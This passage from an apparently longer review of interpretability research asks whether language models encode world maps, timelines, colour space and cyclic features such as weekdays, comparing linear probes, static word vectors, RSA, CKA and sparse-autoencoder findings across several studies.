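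Three popular sets of static word vectors gave an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, compared with published scores of 0.88–0.91 and 0.79–0.84 for the Llama-2 models. The static scores exclude names with no word in the vectors' vocabulary, which make up 8–15% of the places. The static scores are about as high as the 0.61 and 0.60 that Garg obtained from spelling alone. The clues from spelling and from neighbouring words probably overlap, since a word typical of one language is distinctive in both.

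Barenholtz also looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of places in each direction. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to the names of American universities such as Purdue, and southern ones to words like "mozambican" and "dengue". Similarity to some of these words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although the words mostly indicate a region or a country.

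Averaging word vectors has a weakness. A word's vector mixes everything the word can refer to, as Konkol and colleagues had already found with Kobe, and a name of several words may refer to something that none of them suggests alone. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. Each vector represents one particular place or person and does not depend on how the name is spelled. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table compares all the methods on those names only.

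| Representation | Places, $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error (km) | Figures, $R^2$ | Figures, median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
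| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For year of death, the article vectors and Llama-2-7B differ in $R^2$ by 0.01 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.05), which is too little to tell them apart. For places, the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B and score about 0.11 below Llama-2-7B. A table of fixed vectors, with no processing of the name, therefore achieves most of the score that had made the Llama-2 maps look remarkable.

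The static vectors compare less well with the language models when error is measured in kilometres. Llama-2-7B's median error is 758 km, against 2,448 km for the article vectors. Pythia-2.8B has the same $R^2$ as the article vectors but only about half their median error. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it substantially even when many predictions are good, and this may have happened with Pythia.

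Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors also start with an advantage, because someone has already matched each name to an article, whereas a transformer that receives only the name has to work out what it refers to. The vectors learn from Wikipedia, the source of the place names, and from links that its editors chose, so they draw on more than which words occur together in ordinary text. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that stored associations can support most of the probe's performance once the referent is fixed, not as a fair competitor.

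Names that have an article vector are easier for every method. On the remaining places, Llama-2-7B's $R^2$ drops from about 0.9 to 0.7.

Barenholtz averaged the vectors that Llama-2-7B assigns to the tokens of a place name before its first layer. These averages scored 0.53 on latitude and 0.60 on longitude, about the same as the static vectors, while a later layer of the same model scored 0.88 on both. The model's advantage over static vectors therefore comes from how its layers process the name, not from averaging its tokens.

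### How high country labels can score

A probe can predict city latitudes closely even if the model has only country labels, as in the country-membership explanation. For example, six cities have these latitudes, rounded to whole degrees: Oslo (60) and Trondheim (63) in Norway, Milan (45) and Naples (41) in Italy, and Nairobi (−1) and Mombasa (−4) in Kenya. A probe with access only to each city's country would predict the average latitude of that country's cities, which is 61.5 for Norway, 43 for Italy and −2.5 for Kenya.

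The squared errors of this probe add up to 17. The overall mean of the six latitudes is 34, and their squared distances from it add up to 4,356. So

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{17}{4356} \approx 0.996$$

The probe gets an $R^2$ close to 1 without any information about whether Oslo or Trondheim is further north. Another probe that got the gap between the two cities in each country exactly right, but placed every country 10 degrees from its true position, would have squared errors totalling 600 and an $R^2$ of only 0.86. When most of the variation is between countries, $R^2$ mostly measures whether the probe puts each place in the right country.

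In the real data, too, knowing only the country or century is enough to predict locations or dates accurately. Barenholtz built an *oracle*, a predictor that is given each test place's true country and returns the mean coordinates of that country's training places. Its $R^2$ was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2-70B's 0.91. A similar oracle for historical figures, given the century of death, scored 1.00 to two decimal places.

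To measure how well the predictions capture location within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. A predictor that has only country labels scores 0 on this measure. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.20 and 0.12, and averaged GloVe vectors scored 0.06 and 0.05. On the names that have article vectors, those vectors scored 0.25 and 0.11, while Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and 0.24.

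Within continents, Llama-2-7B does much better than GloVe, scoring 0.80 for latitude against 0.33, but the country oracle scores 0.92. Identifying the country could therefore account for most of the model's ordering. Within centuries, no method orders the historical figures well. The best correlation is 0.14, from the article vectors.

Barenholtz infers that the language models' advantage over static word vectors lies mostly in sorting names into the right country or century. Richer word associations should help with this, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people of one century share events and vocabulary. These shared features don't determine where a town lies within its country.

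The inference is stronger for places than for dates. The figures' death dates span nearly 2,800 years, so any predictor accurate to the century must score close to 1. A representation that placed people in the correct century out of 29, with the centuries in order, would already be a usable timeline. But the score cannot show whether that order is in the activations or comes from the dates the researcher gave the probe.

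Even for places, weak ordering within countries does not rule out a map, because an imprecise map would also produce it. Llama-2-7B's median error of about 760 km exceeds the length of many European countries, so the model could place every country correctly relative to its neighbours and still scramble the towns inside each one.

A probe that Gurnee and Tegmark trained only on places in the United States gives a more direct measurement for that country. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.80 with Llama-2-7B. Country labels cannot contribute to that score, because all the places share the same one. State labels could, so the same argument would apply to states. Barenholtz did not analyse that dataset.

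### Subtracting the country from the activations

A low score within countries could mean that the activations contain little information about where a place is in its country, or that the probe uses that information poorly. Barenholtz distinguished between these explanations by changing the activations before fitting the probe. He predicted each place's activation from its country alone and subtracted the prediction, which is roughly the country's average activation. For historical figures, he did the same with centuries.

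For places, this removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance of the activations, and $R^2$ fell from 0.88 to 0.01. A perfect map would show a similar fall. Suppose a model stored the exact latitudes of the six cities in the example. After the subtraction, Oslo would be at −1.5 and Trondheim at +1.5, Milan at +2 and Naples at −2, and Nairobi at +1.5 and Mombasa at −1.5. The best linear probe on these numbers has an $R^2$ of 17/4,356, or 0.004, because latitude varies mostly between countries and the subtraction removes those differences. The fall in $R^2$ therefore doesn't show whether the model stores a map or a list of labels.

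A new probe, fitted after the subtraction, ordered places within countries better than the original probe had. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. For Pythia-2.8B, it rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude. Most of the original probe's error came from placing countries wrongly, so fitting it presumably improved the placement of countries at the expense of finer differences. The activations therefore contain considerably more information about positions within countries than the first analysis suggests, and the country labels in the rival explanation cannot provide that information.

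Word associations might still supply the ordering, since the name of a town in Bavaria appears near different words from the name of one on the Baltic coast. Barenholtz tested this by also removing whatever the averaged static vectors could predict beyond country membership. The correlations for Llama-2-7B fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same amount of variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52, so the loss of variance does not fully explain the drop, but most of the ordering remained. However, the averaged vectors are his weakest baseline, and the article vectors would probably have accounted for more of the ordering.

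For figures, what little ordering there was within centuries nearly vanished, from 0.13 to 0.03.

In a separate test, Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that the static vectors could predict, without first removing country or century. This removed a third or less of the variance but most of the probe's predictive power. Llama-2-7B's $R^2$ fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, depending on the set of static vectors, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. Removing random directions with the same variance made almost no difference. The language model and the static vectors therefore overlap heavily in the part of the activations that the probe uses. But both contain country and century, and Barenholtz notes that this test cannot show whether they share anything more.

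### Continents and periods left out

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, so the probe could still use neighbouring countries to place it in roughly the right area. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, which removed the neighbours as well.

Every representation failed to predict the coordinates of places on a continent left out of the training data. Over all five continents together, $R^2$ was negative for both latitude and longitude. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe −0.52 and −0.89, and the article vectors −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, compared with 8 degrees when the training data included places from every continent.

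If Llama-2-7B laid out the world on a flat grid, with longitude increasing steadily along one direction, a probe trained on Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania could extend the scale to the Americas. The probe's failure to do so is evidence against such a grid, but it does not rule out every kind of map. A layout that follows the curve of the globe could also fail this test, because a flat surface fitted to one part of a curved surface drifts away from it elsewhere.

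The probes also had some partial successes that the overall scores don't show. For Asia, the median error in latitude was 6.5 degrees for Llama-2-7B and 12 for GloVe. The other continents cover most of Asia's latitudes, so this probe did not have to go beyond its training range. Llama-2-7B had smaller errors than GloVe in eight of the ten combinations of continent and coordinate, and had larger errors only for the Americas.

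For dates, Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each period in turn. The transformers did stay slightly above zero on this test, with scores of 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, while GloVe scored −0.11 and the article vectors −0.27. The article vectors had scored level with Llama-2-7B when every period was in the training data, so equal scores on familiar periods did not mean that the two would do equally well on a new one.

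Most of the error came from the two ends of the timeline. Llama-2-7B's median error was 509 years for the earliest block, which ends in 1150, and 337 years for the latest, which starts in 1815, compared with 97 to 133 years for the three blocks between them. The news axis of Feuerstein and colleagues was also less accurate at its ends.

The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, and he notes that the strongest claims concern much larger models, which may generalise better to a continent left out of the probe's training data. He also compares probe scores for only two of Gurnee and Tegmark's six collections. He does not address their experiments with prompts, the single neurons they found that track location and date, or whether the models use these encodings.

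He claims that distributional associations would also produce accurate decoding, even on names the probe has never seen, but he does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. He recommends that researchers who report a probe score also run static vectors on the same items, and say whether the model's advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or something different in kind. One test would use places and events whose described location or date conflicts with what their names, and the words they usually appear with, suggest.

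## Comparing colour words in language models with human colour perception

Studies of colour compare language models with human judgements of how similar two colours look, or with a colour space that approximates those judgements. No physical quantity measures this similarity, whereas researchers can score a probe for latitude against a measurement that doesn't depend on any observer. The wavelength of light comes closest, but it doesn't match perceived similarity at the ends of the spectrum. Violet and red have the most different wavelengths people can see, yet they look more alike than red and green do.

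### Colour chips and a space of perceived differences

Comparisons with human colour perception usually use *CIELAB*, a colour space that describes each colour with three numbers. L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. The space is designed so that the distance between two colours approximates how different they look.

Researchers connect positions in this space to words using *Munsell chips*, which are standardised colour samples. The chart used to study colour naming has 330 chips, each with known CIELAB coordinates, and researchers can show people a chip and ask them to name its colour. One word can cover many chips, so a colour word corresponds to a region of the space rather than a point. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes human colour categories as "graded and unequal in extent", which means that some chips are better examples of "green" than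 others, and some words cover far more chips than others.

### Comparing distances without a probe

A word's vector in a language model may have a thousand entries, while its position in CIELAB has three, so the two can't be compared directly. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares distances instead. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of colours in one space, does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists. Here is an invented example with three colours:

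| Pair | Distance in colour space | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 40 | 0.2 |
| Red and blue | 120 | 0.6 |
| Orange and blue | 130 | 0.5 |

Red and orange are the closest pair in both spaces, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed. Kendall's $\tau$, which the earlier longitude test also used to measure agreement between orderings, compares the rows two at a time. Two of the three comparisons give the same order in both spaces and one does not, so $\tau = (2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. If the last distance in the model were 0.7, $\tau$ would be 1. It would also be 1 if the model's distances were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9, because $\tau$ depends only on their order.

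Unlike a probe, RSA has no weights to fit, so the geometry it measures can't come from the researcher's labels. But it also can't filter out differences between activations that are unrelated to colour.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) turns the distances in each space into similarities, subtracts the averages, and measures how well the two tables of similarities match, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. Unlike a rank correlation, CKA depends on the sizes of the similarities, but rotating or uniformly rescaling a space doesn't change the score.

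### The founding study

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, were the first to make this comparison in detail with transformers. Their human data came from an earlier study in which 51 Americans gave each of the 330 chips a one-word name of their own choice. They kept the 18 most common of the 122 resulting words, from "red" and "blue" to "maroon" and "lavender", and placed each at the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name.

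They then obtained vectors for the same words from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three transformers trained only on text. They tried each word alone, in random sentences from the web, and in sentences built from three templates, such as "the skirt is red". The template sentences used the same objects for every colour, so differences between the vectors could not come from different contexts.

The baselines were fastText, a set of static word vectors, and a simpler method based on *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). PMI measures how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict, and a colour word's vector is the list of its PMI values with every other word. The table shows the results, with the template sentences for the two transformers. The linear map in the last column predicts a chip's CIELAB coordinates, and its score is the share of variance explained minus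 the share explained after shuffling the chips' colours.

| Representation | RSA, Kendall's $\tau$ | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, three window sizes | 0.11–0.17 | 0.70–0.72 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT-large, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA-large, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The agreement is weak but real, since shuffling the colours made the RSA correlations statistically insignificant in every setup. For example, purple, lavender and pink are among the nearest neighbours of violet in both BERT and CIELAB, while aqua, olive and black are among the furthest.

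Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the structure of colour space "markedly better" than simple word statistics. Their RSA scores only partly support this. FastText scored about the same as the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, and higher than those models' averages over all layers (0.19 and 0.16). The highest score, 0.33, came from a layer of RoBERTa when the model was given only the colour word, but the average over its layers in that condition was close to zero. Within the BERT family, the best layer's score rose with model size, from 0.077 in the smallest model to 0.24 in the largest, though not at every step.

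The linear map scores are much higher, but they say less about the layout of the word vectors. To get a vector for a chip, Abdou and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words people had used for it. If 70% of people call a chip blue and 30% call it turquoise, its vector is

$$x = 0.7\,v_{\text{blue}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{turquoise}}$$

Eighteen vectors with a thousand entries each are almost always linearly independent, so some linear map sends every word's vector $v$ to the average colour $c$ of the chips with that name. For a chip represented by $0.7\,v_{\text{blue}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{turquoise}}$, this map gives $0.7\,c_{\text{blue}} + 0.3\,c_{\text{turquoise}}$, which is a good estimate of the chip's colour. The map would give the same estimate if each word had a random vector. Leaving chips out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the remaining chips are mixtures of the same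 18 words. Shuffling the colours doesn't detect it either, because shuffling breaks the link between names and colours that the map relies on, so the estimates would get worse even with random vectors.

This is the same problem as with the country labels, but with colour names. It may explain why representations as different as PMI lists and BERT activations score within 0.08 of each other.

Abdou and colleagues also examined how many of a vector's entries the linear map needs. About 10 entries explain roughly 40% of the variance in colour, and 30 to 40 explain about 70%, nearly as much as the whole vector. They describe this as a low-dimensional subspace. However, the number of entries depends on the model's arbitrary choice of axes, and any linear map to three coordinates can use at most three directions.

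### Warm and cool colours

In all the models and baselines, the representations of reds, oranges and yellows matched CIELAB better than those of blues and greens. Abdou and colleagues connect this to earlier work on colour naming, which found that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones, meaning that a listener needs fewer guesses to find the right colour chip from its name. The proposed reason is that the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this bias affects how people write about colours and, through that writing, the models.

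When they tested the connection directly, predictions were worse for chips whose names were less informative to a listener, but the correlations were weak, at 0.12 to 0.17.

Statistics about the words themselves better explained how well each colour word matched CIELAB. Words that often appeared in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", where they convey little or nothing about how something looks, matched less well. Words that modified a wider range of nouns matched better, as did words that were ordinary adjectives in a larger share of their uses. How often a word appeared in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference, although such sentences seem the most direct way to learn a colour from text.

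### Naming colours from a few examples

A model's colour vectors could have the right layout even if the model couldn't apply that layout to anything outside language. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 could apply it, using the models' output and not their activations. They wrote colours as RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. Each prompt listed 63 codes with their names. Six were the primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 came from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. The model then had to name the code for a colour outside that region, such as navy blue.

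Web pages are full of tables of RGB codes, so a model might have memorised the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the RGB space, which gave every colour a wrong code but kept the distances between colours the same. In a second control, they assigned names to codes at random. A model that relies on the relations between colours should do equally well with the original and rotated codes and badly with the random ones.

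A similar test used compass directions, shown as small grids of zeros with a single 1. After examples of north, east and northeast, for instance, the model had to label grids showing south or west. The figures below are GPT-3's accuracy on words that did not appear in the prompt.

| Task and measure | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, first answer | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Colours, any of three answers | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
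| Directions, first answer | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Directions, any of three answers | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

GPT-3 showed the expected pattern on both tasks. The GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly failed, and the smallest often produced words that weren't colours at all. GPT-3's wrong answers also tended to be close to the right colour, at an average distance of 96 units, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random. For example, it called dark red "wine".

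However, the colour result may have a simpler explanation. The scoring accepted any part of the correct name, so "blue" counted as right for "navy blue", and plain blue was always in the prompt. A model could therefore score well by copying the name of the nearest example, even in the rotated world. Patel and Pavlick report that requiring the full name lowered the scores but did not change the trends.

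Copying works less well for directions, since the prompt contained no example of south. But a model gets three attempts in the last row, and three different random guesses among eight directions would succeed 37.5% of the time. GPT-3's 0.60 is higher than that, but by less than the comparison with the random world suggests.

### Asking models how similar two colours are

CIELAB only approximates human perception, so two studies compared models with people's similarity ratings. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), GPT models rated the similarity of pairs from a classic set of 14 colours. The prompt gave each colour as a *hex code* (an RGB code in another notation, such as #FF0000 for red) and included three human ratings as examples. The average of ten ratings from GPT-4 correlated with the human ratings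 at 0.89. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's ratings for 23 colours produced a map that looked like the colour wheel.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but Marjieh and colleagues attribute its improvement over earlier models to more or better text, because the improvement was no larger for colour (0.15) than for musical pitch (0.16).

A correlation of 0.89 is hard to interpret without knowing what a simple formula would achieve. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) provides this comparison for 93 colours, using ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision. GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.77 and GPT-3.5's at 0.62, compared with 0.71 for distances in CIELAB and 0.60 for distances between the raw RGB codes. GPT-3.5 therefore matched the human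 ratings hardly better than a simple calculation on the codes in its prompt. The correlation of 0.71 also shows that CIELAB only approximates human judgements, at least across this wide range of colours.

A correlation can be high because two spaces agree on broad groups, such as reds and blues, even if they disagree on the shades within each group. Kawakita and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which an algorithm receives the two tables of distances without any colour labels. It has to work out which colour in one table corresponds to which in the other, by minimising

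$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between colours $i$ and $j$ in the first table, $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between colours $k$ and $l$ in the second, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight with which the algorithm pairs colour $i$ with colour $k$. A good pairing matches distances in the first table with similar distances in the second.

| Compared with typical human ratings | Correlation | Colours paired correctly |
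|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random pairing would be right 1.1% of the time. GPT-4 and CIELAB have only slightly different correlations, but GPT-4 is much better at pairing, so its ratings can't be a simple copy of CIELAB distances.

The low pairing rates need careful interpretation because a space can fail this test by being too symmetrical, even when most of its distances are about right. If colours lay evenly around a perfect circle, for example, the algorithm could rotate the circle by a quarter turn and pair every colour wrongly without changing any distances.

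GPT-4's result is strong evidence that a model can reproduce fine differences in human colour similarity. However, Kawakita and colleagues studied only the model's answers and had no access to its activations. They leave open whether its internal layout of colours resembles the human one.

### Following the match through the layers

Two studies from 2026 looked for such a layout inside open models, one layer at a time. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) tested two Llama 3 models, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B on colour, pitch, emotion and taste. For colour, they gave each model a short prompt ending in a hex code and recorded the activation at the last token. At every layer, they measured how well the distances between activations agreed with human ratings from Marjieh and colleagues' collection. They used RSA and a second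 method, which rotates a two-dimensional map of the activations to best fit a map of the human ratings.

In the first layers, the colours formed only scattered local groups. They then formed a loop like the human colour wheel, and the match peaked in the early-to-middle layers before fading. Three of the four models followed this pattern, but in Qwen the match recovered briefly in the deeper layers before falling again near the end. Emotion words kept their human-like arrangement through more of the later layers than colours did, while the arrangement of tastes appeared early and faded quickly.

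Part of the initial rise may come from the hex codes. The model needs a few layers to combine the several tokens of a code such as #9B081A into a representation of the colour. This step alone would produce some of the match with human ratings, because RGB distances already correlate with those ratings at 0.60 in the data of Kawakita and colleagues. Singh and Chopra warn against treating similar geometry as evidence of human-like perception.

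*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) uses words instead of codes. Its main dataset has 8,521 colour descriptions in ten languages, mostly plain ones such as "dark green". A second dataset has 21,364 names in six languages, which are more inventive, such as "garden's darkest night". Loyola and colleagues averaged the activations over each description's tokens and used CKA to compare these averages with CIELAB at each layer of five text-only models and one that also processes images.

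Loyola and colleagues report that the match between colour words and human colour perception peaks in the early-to-intermediate layers. In their detailed results for English, however, it peaks at layer 0 for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and at layer 1 for two Gemma models. Layer 0 is the lookup table, so its vectors are effectively static word vectors. For places, by contrast, Llama-2-7B's later layers held far more information about location than its lookup table did.

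CKA peaked at only about 0.2 for all five models and fell to between 0.02 and 0.10 by the last layer. It depended heavily on the wording of the descriptions. Loyola and colleagues divided the English descriptions into 2,916 that contain a *basic colour term*, one of eleven common words such as "red", "brown" or "gray", and 1,761 that don't, such as "dull teal". The table gives the CKA with CIELAB for the four models they tested on the full set.

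| Model | Basic term, peak | Basic term, last layer | No basic term, peak | No basic term, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Loyola and colleagues suggest that a basic term evokes a standard category corresponding to a region of colour space. Shared words could produce much of the same effect. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, so their averaged vectors are similar, as are their colours. This would happen even if the vector for "green" had no sensible relation to the one for "blue". Descriptions without a basic term probably share fewer words, so they would benefit less.

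### What a fading match implies

The later layers may still hold the colour information despite their lower RSA or CKA scores. Suppose a model reproduces the colour-space distances from the three-colour example exactly: 40 between red and orange, 120 between red and blue, and 130 between orange and blue. A later layer then encodes the fact that "orange" is also a fruit by moving the word's vector 300 units in a direction perpendicular to all the colour differences. Red is now 303 units from orange but still 120 from blue. Kendall's $\tau$ drops from 1 to 0.33, but a linear probe could ignore the new direction and read the colours as accurately as before.

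Later layers could plausibly add such differences, because they prepare the prediction of the next token. A full stop is likely to follow both "the skirt is red" and "the skirt is blue". Loyola and colleagues found that the match with CIELAB was closely related to *effective rank*, which measures how evenly an activation's variation is spread over different directions. The match was poor where a few directions dominated. They interpret this as compression that loses fine distinctions. The result would also fit the fruit example, in which a few large differences unrelated to colour obscure the smaller ones.

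Linear probes can help distinguish these explanations. Loyola and colleagues trained probes to classify colours as warm or cool. The best layers reached 96.7% accuracy in Mistral-7B, 95.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and 90.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, although these models' overall match with CIELAB never rose much above 0.2. Warmth is thus easy to decode even where colour accounts for little of the geometry. Accuracy declined towards the last layers, so some of the information probably disappears or becomes harder to read linearly.

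The best probes were at layers 2 to 6, slightly later than the layers where the match peaked in the English data. Loyola and colleagues say that the match predicts how well probes perform, and cite a correlation of 0.70 across the layers of one model, but only 15 of the 120 such correlations they computed were statistically significant.

### Perception or naming habits?

Loyola and colleagues conclude that language models learn how people talk about colour rather than how people see it. For their main evidence, they took colours with descriptions in two languages and used CKA to compare the model's layouts for the two languages. Depending on the model, the average CKA score was between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer 0 and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last layer. The layouts for different languages resembled each other much more than they resembled CIELAB.

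The size of this gap is uncertain, partly because CKA tends to be higher in small samples. When Loyola and colleagues cut the English data to 122 descriptions, Mistral's last-layer match with CIELAB rose from about 0.05 to 0.10. The comparisons between languages also use small samples, with fewer than 300 descriptions for several languages in the main dataset. Loyola and colleagues advise against reading CKA values as absolute measures.

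Perception and naming are also hard to separate in principle. People give colours the same name largely because they look alike, so a model that learned only naming habits would still agree with perception to some extent. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar. So even in humans, a layout of colours that matches perception can come from language.

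Comparing languages that divide colours differently is one way to see how words affect a model's colour naming. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 name the 330 Munsell chips from a list of 15 words, once in English and once in Russian. In Russian, it chose *siniy* most often for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The hex codes were identical in both languages, so the difference between GPT-4's English and Russian answers must come from the words. Its naming did not match people's exactly, and in English it chose "turquoise" most often for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

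Another way is to look within a single colour category, where the category name doesn't distinguish the colours, much as Barenholtz did with places within a country. Abdou and colleagues found that the agreement with CIELAB came from broad clusters, such as violet with purple and pink, and that the order within clusters was not consistently right. GPT-4's 91.4% pairing rate suggests that it also captures differences within categories, since an algorithm can't pair 93 colours correctly from broad categories alone. But GPT-4 received hex codes, which specify the exact shade, unlike the word "green".

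## Curves and loops for years, calendar dates and hues

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for shapes without choosing the property in advance. Researchers have to assume an axis to fit a linear probe for latitude, and a layout to make a comparison with CIELAB. If a model arranged the weekdays in a ring, a researcher using either method would have to guess that shape before testing for it.

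### Rings in a dictionary of directions

They used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It gives each direction a strength of zero or more. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so most strengths are zero for any one activation. Many researchers hope that each direction will then correspond to one concept.

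No single direction describes all the points on a ring. The penalty favours a dictionary with many directions spread around the ring, because each point then needs only the few nearest to it. Engels and colleagues saw this arrangement when they trained an SAE with ten directions on points from a circle. Neighbouring directions are similar, so a ring in the activations should produce a group of similar directions in the dictionary.

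They therefore grouped each dictionary's directions by cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activations from each group's directions alone, which removed most of the unrelated content, and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of them by eye. In Mistral 7B, they sorted 65,536 directions from layer 8 into about 2,700 groups and inspected about 2,000 of them.

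GPT-2 and Mistral each had a ring of the days of the week and a ring of months, both in the right order. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century also lay along a curve. In Mistral, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the group was active, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone.

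Mistral arranges the seven weekdays in a ring and can use positions between the named days to represent times between them. Engels and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the activations onto the plane of the weekdays. The early version lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday.

### When two dimensions make one feature

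A two-dimensional plot doesn't show that a model has a two-dimensional feature, because any two unrelated properties also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. They give latitude and longitude as a possible example.
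- The feature is a mixture of cases that don't occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature is *irreducible* if it allows neither split. By this definition, a flat map would be two one-dimensional features if latitude gave no information about longitude. A ring is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other and no straight line contains a large share of its points. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 leaves only 0.8 and −0.8 as possible vertical coordinates, and the coordinates constrain each other in the same way after any rotation.

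Real activations don't satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close each group comes. The first score is the smallest *mutual information* between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, which is how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The second is the largest share of points that fall within a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature should score high on the first measure and low on the second.

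When Engels and colleagues combined the scores, weekdays ranked 9th among GPT-2's 1,000 groups, years 15th and months 28th. Months ranked 105th when the scores were combined another way. The ranking helps narrow the search, but a high rank doesn't guarantee an interpretable shape. They could not say why they had found so few interpretable shapes. They may have failed to recognise some, or missed shapes that need more than two dimensions, or there may be few to find.

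The definition concerns only how the points are distributed. Engels and colleagues tested separately whether the model uses them, by intervening on the weekday and month rings.

### Matching the order and matching the distances

Once a ring appears in a plot, we can ask what the distances along it mean. Modell and colleagues built a theory to answer this. They define a feature as a *metric space*, which is a set of possible values together with a distance between every two of them. For years, the distance could be $|x - y|$. For the days of a year, numbered from 0 to 364, it could be

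$$d(x, y) = \min(|x - y|,\ 365 - |x - y|)$$

which puts 31 December one day from 1 January. A yes-or-no feature is a space with a single value, which is either present or absent. A hierarchy of categories can use distances along the branches of a tree.

A representation can match such a space in *topology* alone or in distances as well. Topology covers the properties that stretching and bending leave unchanged, such as the number of separate pieces and whether a curve closes into a loop. A metro map usually preserves the order of stations on each line and the connections between lines, but not the distances between stations. A match that also preserves distances, up to a common scale, is an *isometry*.

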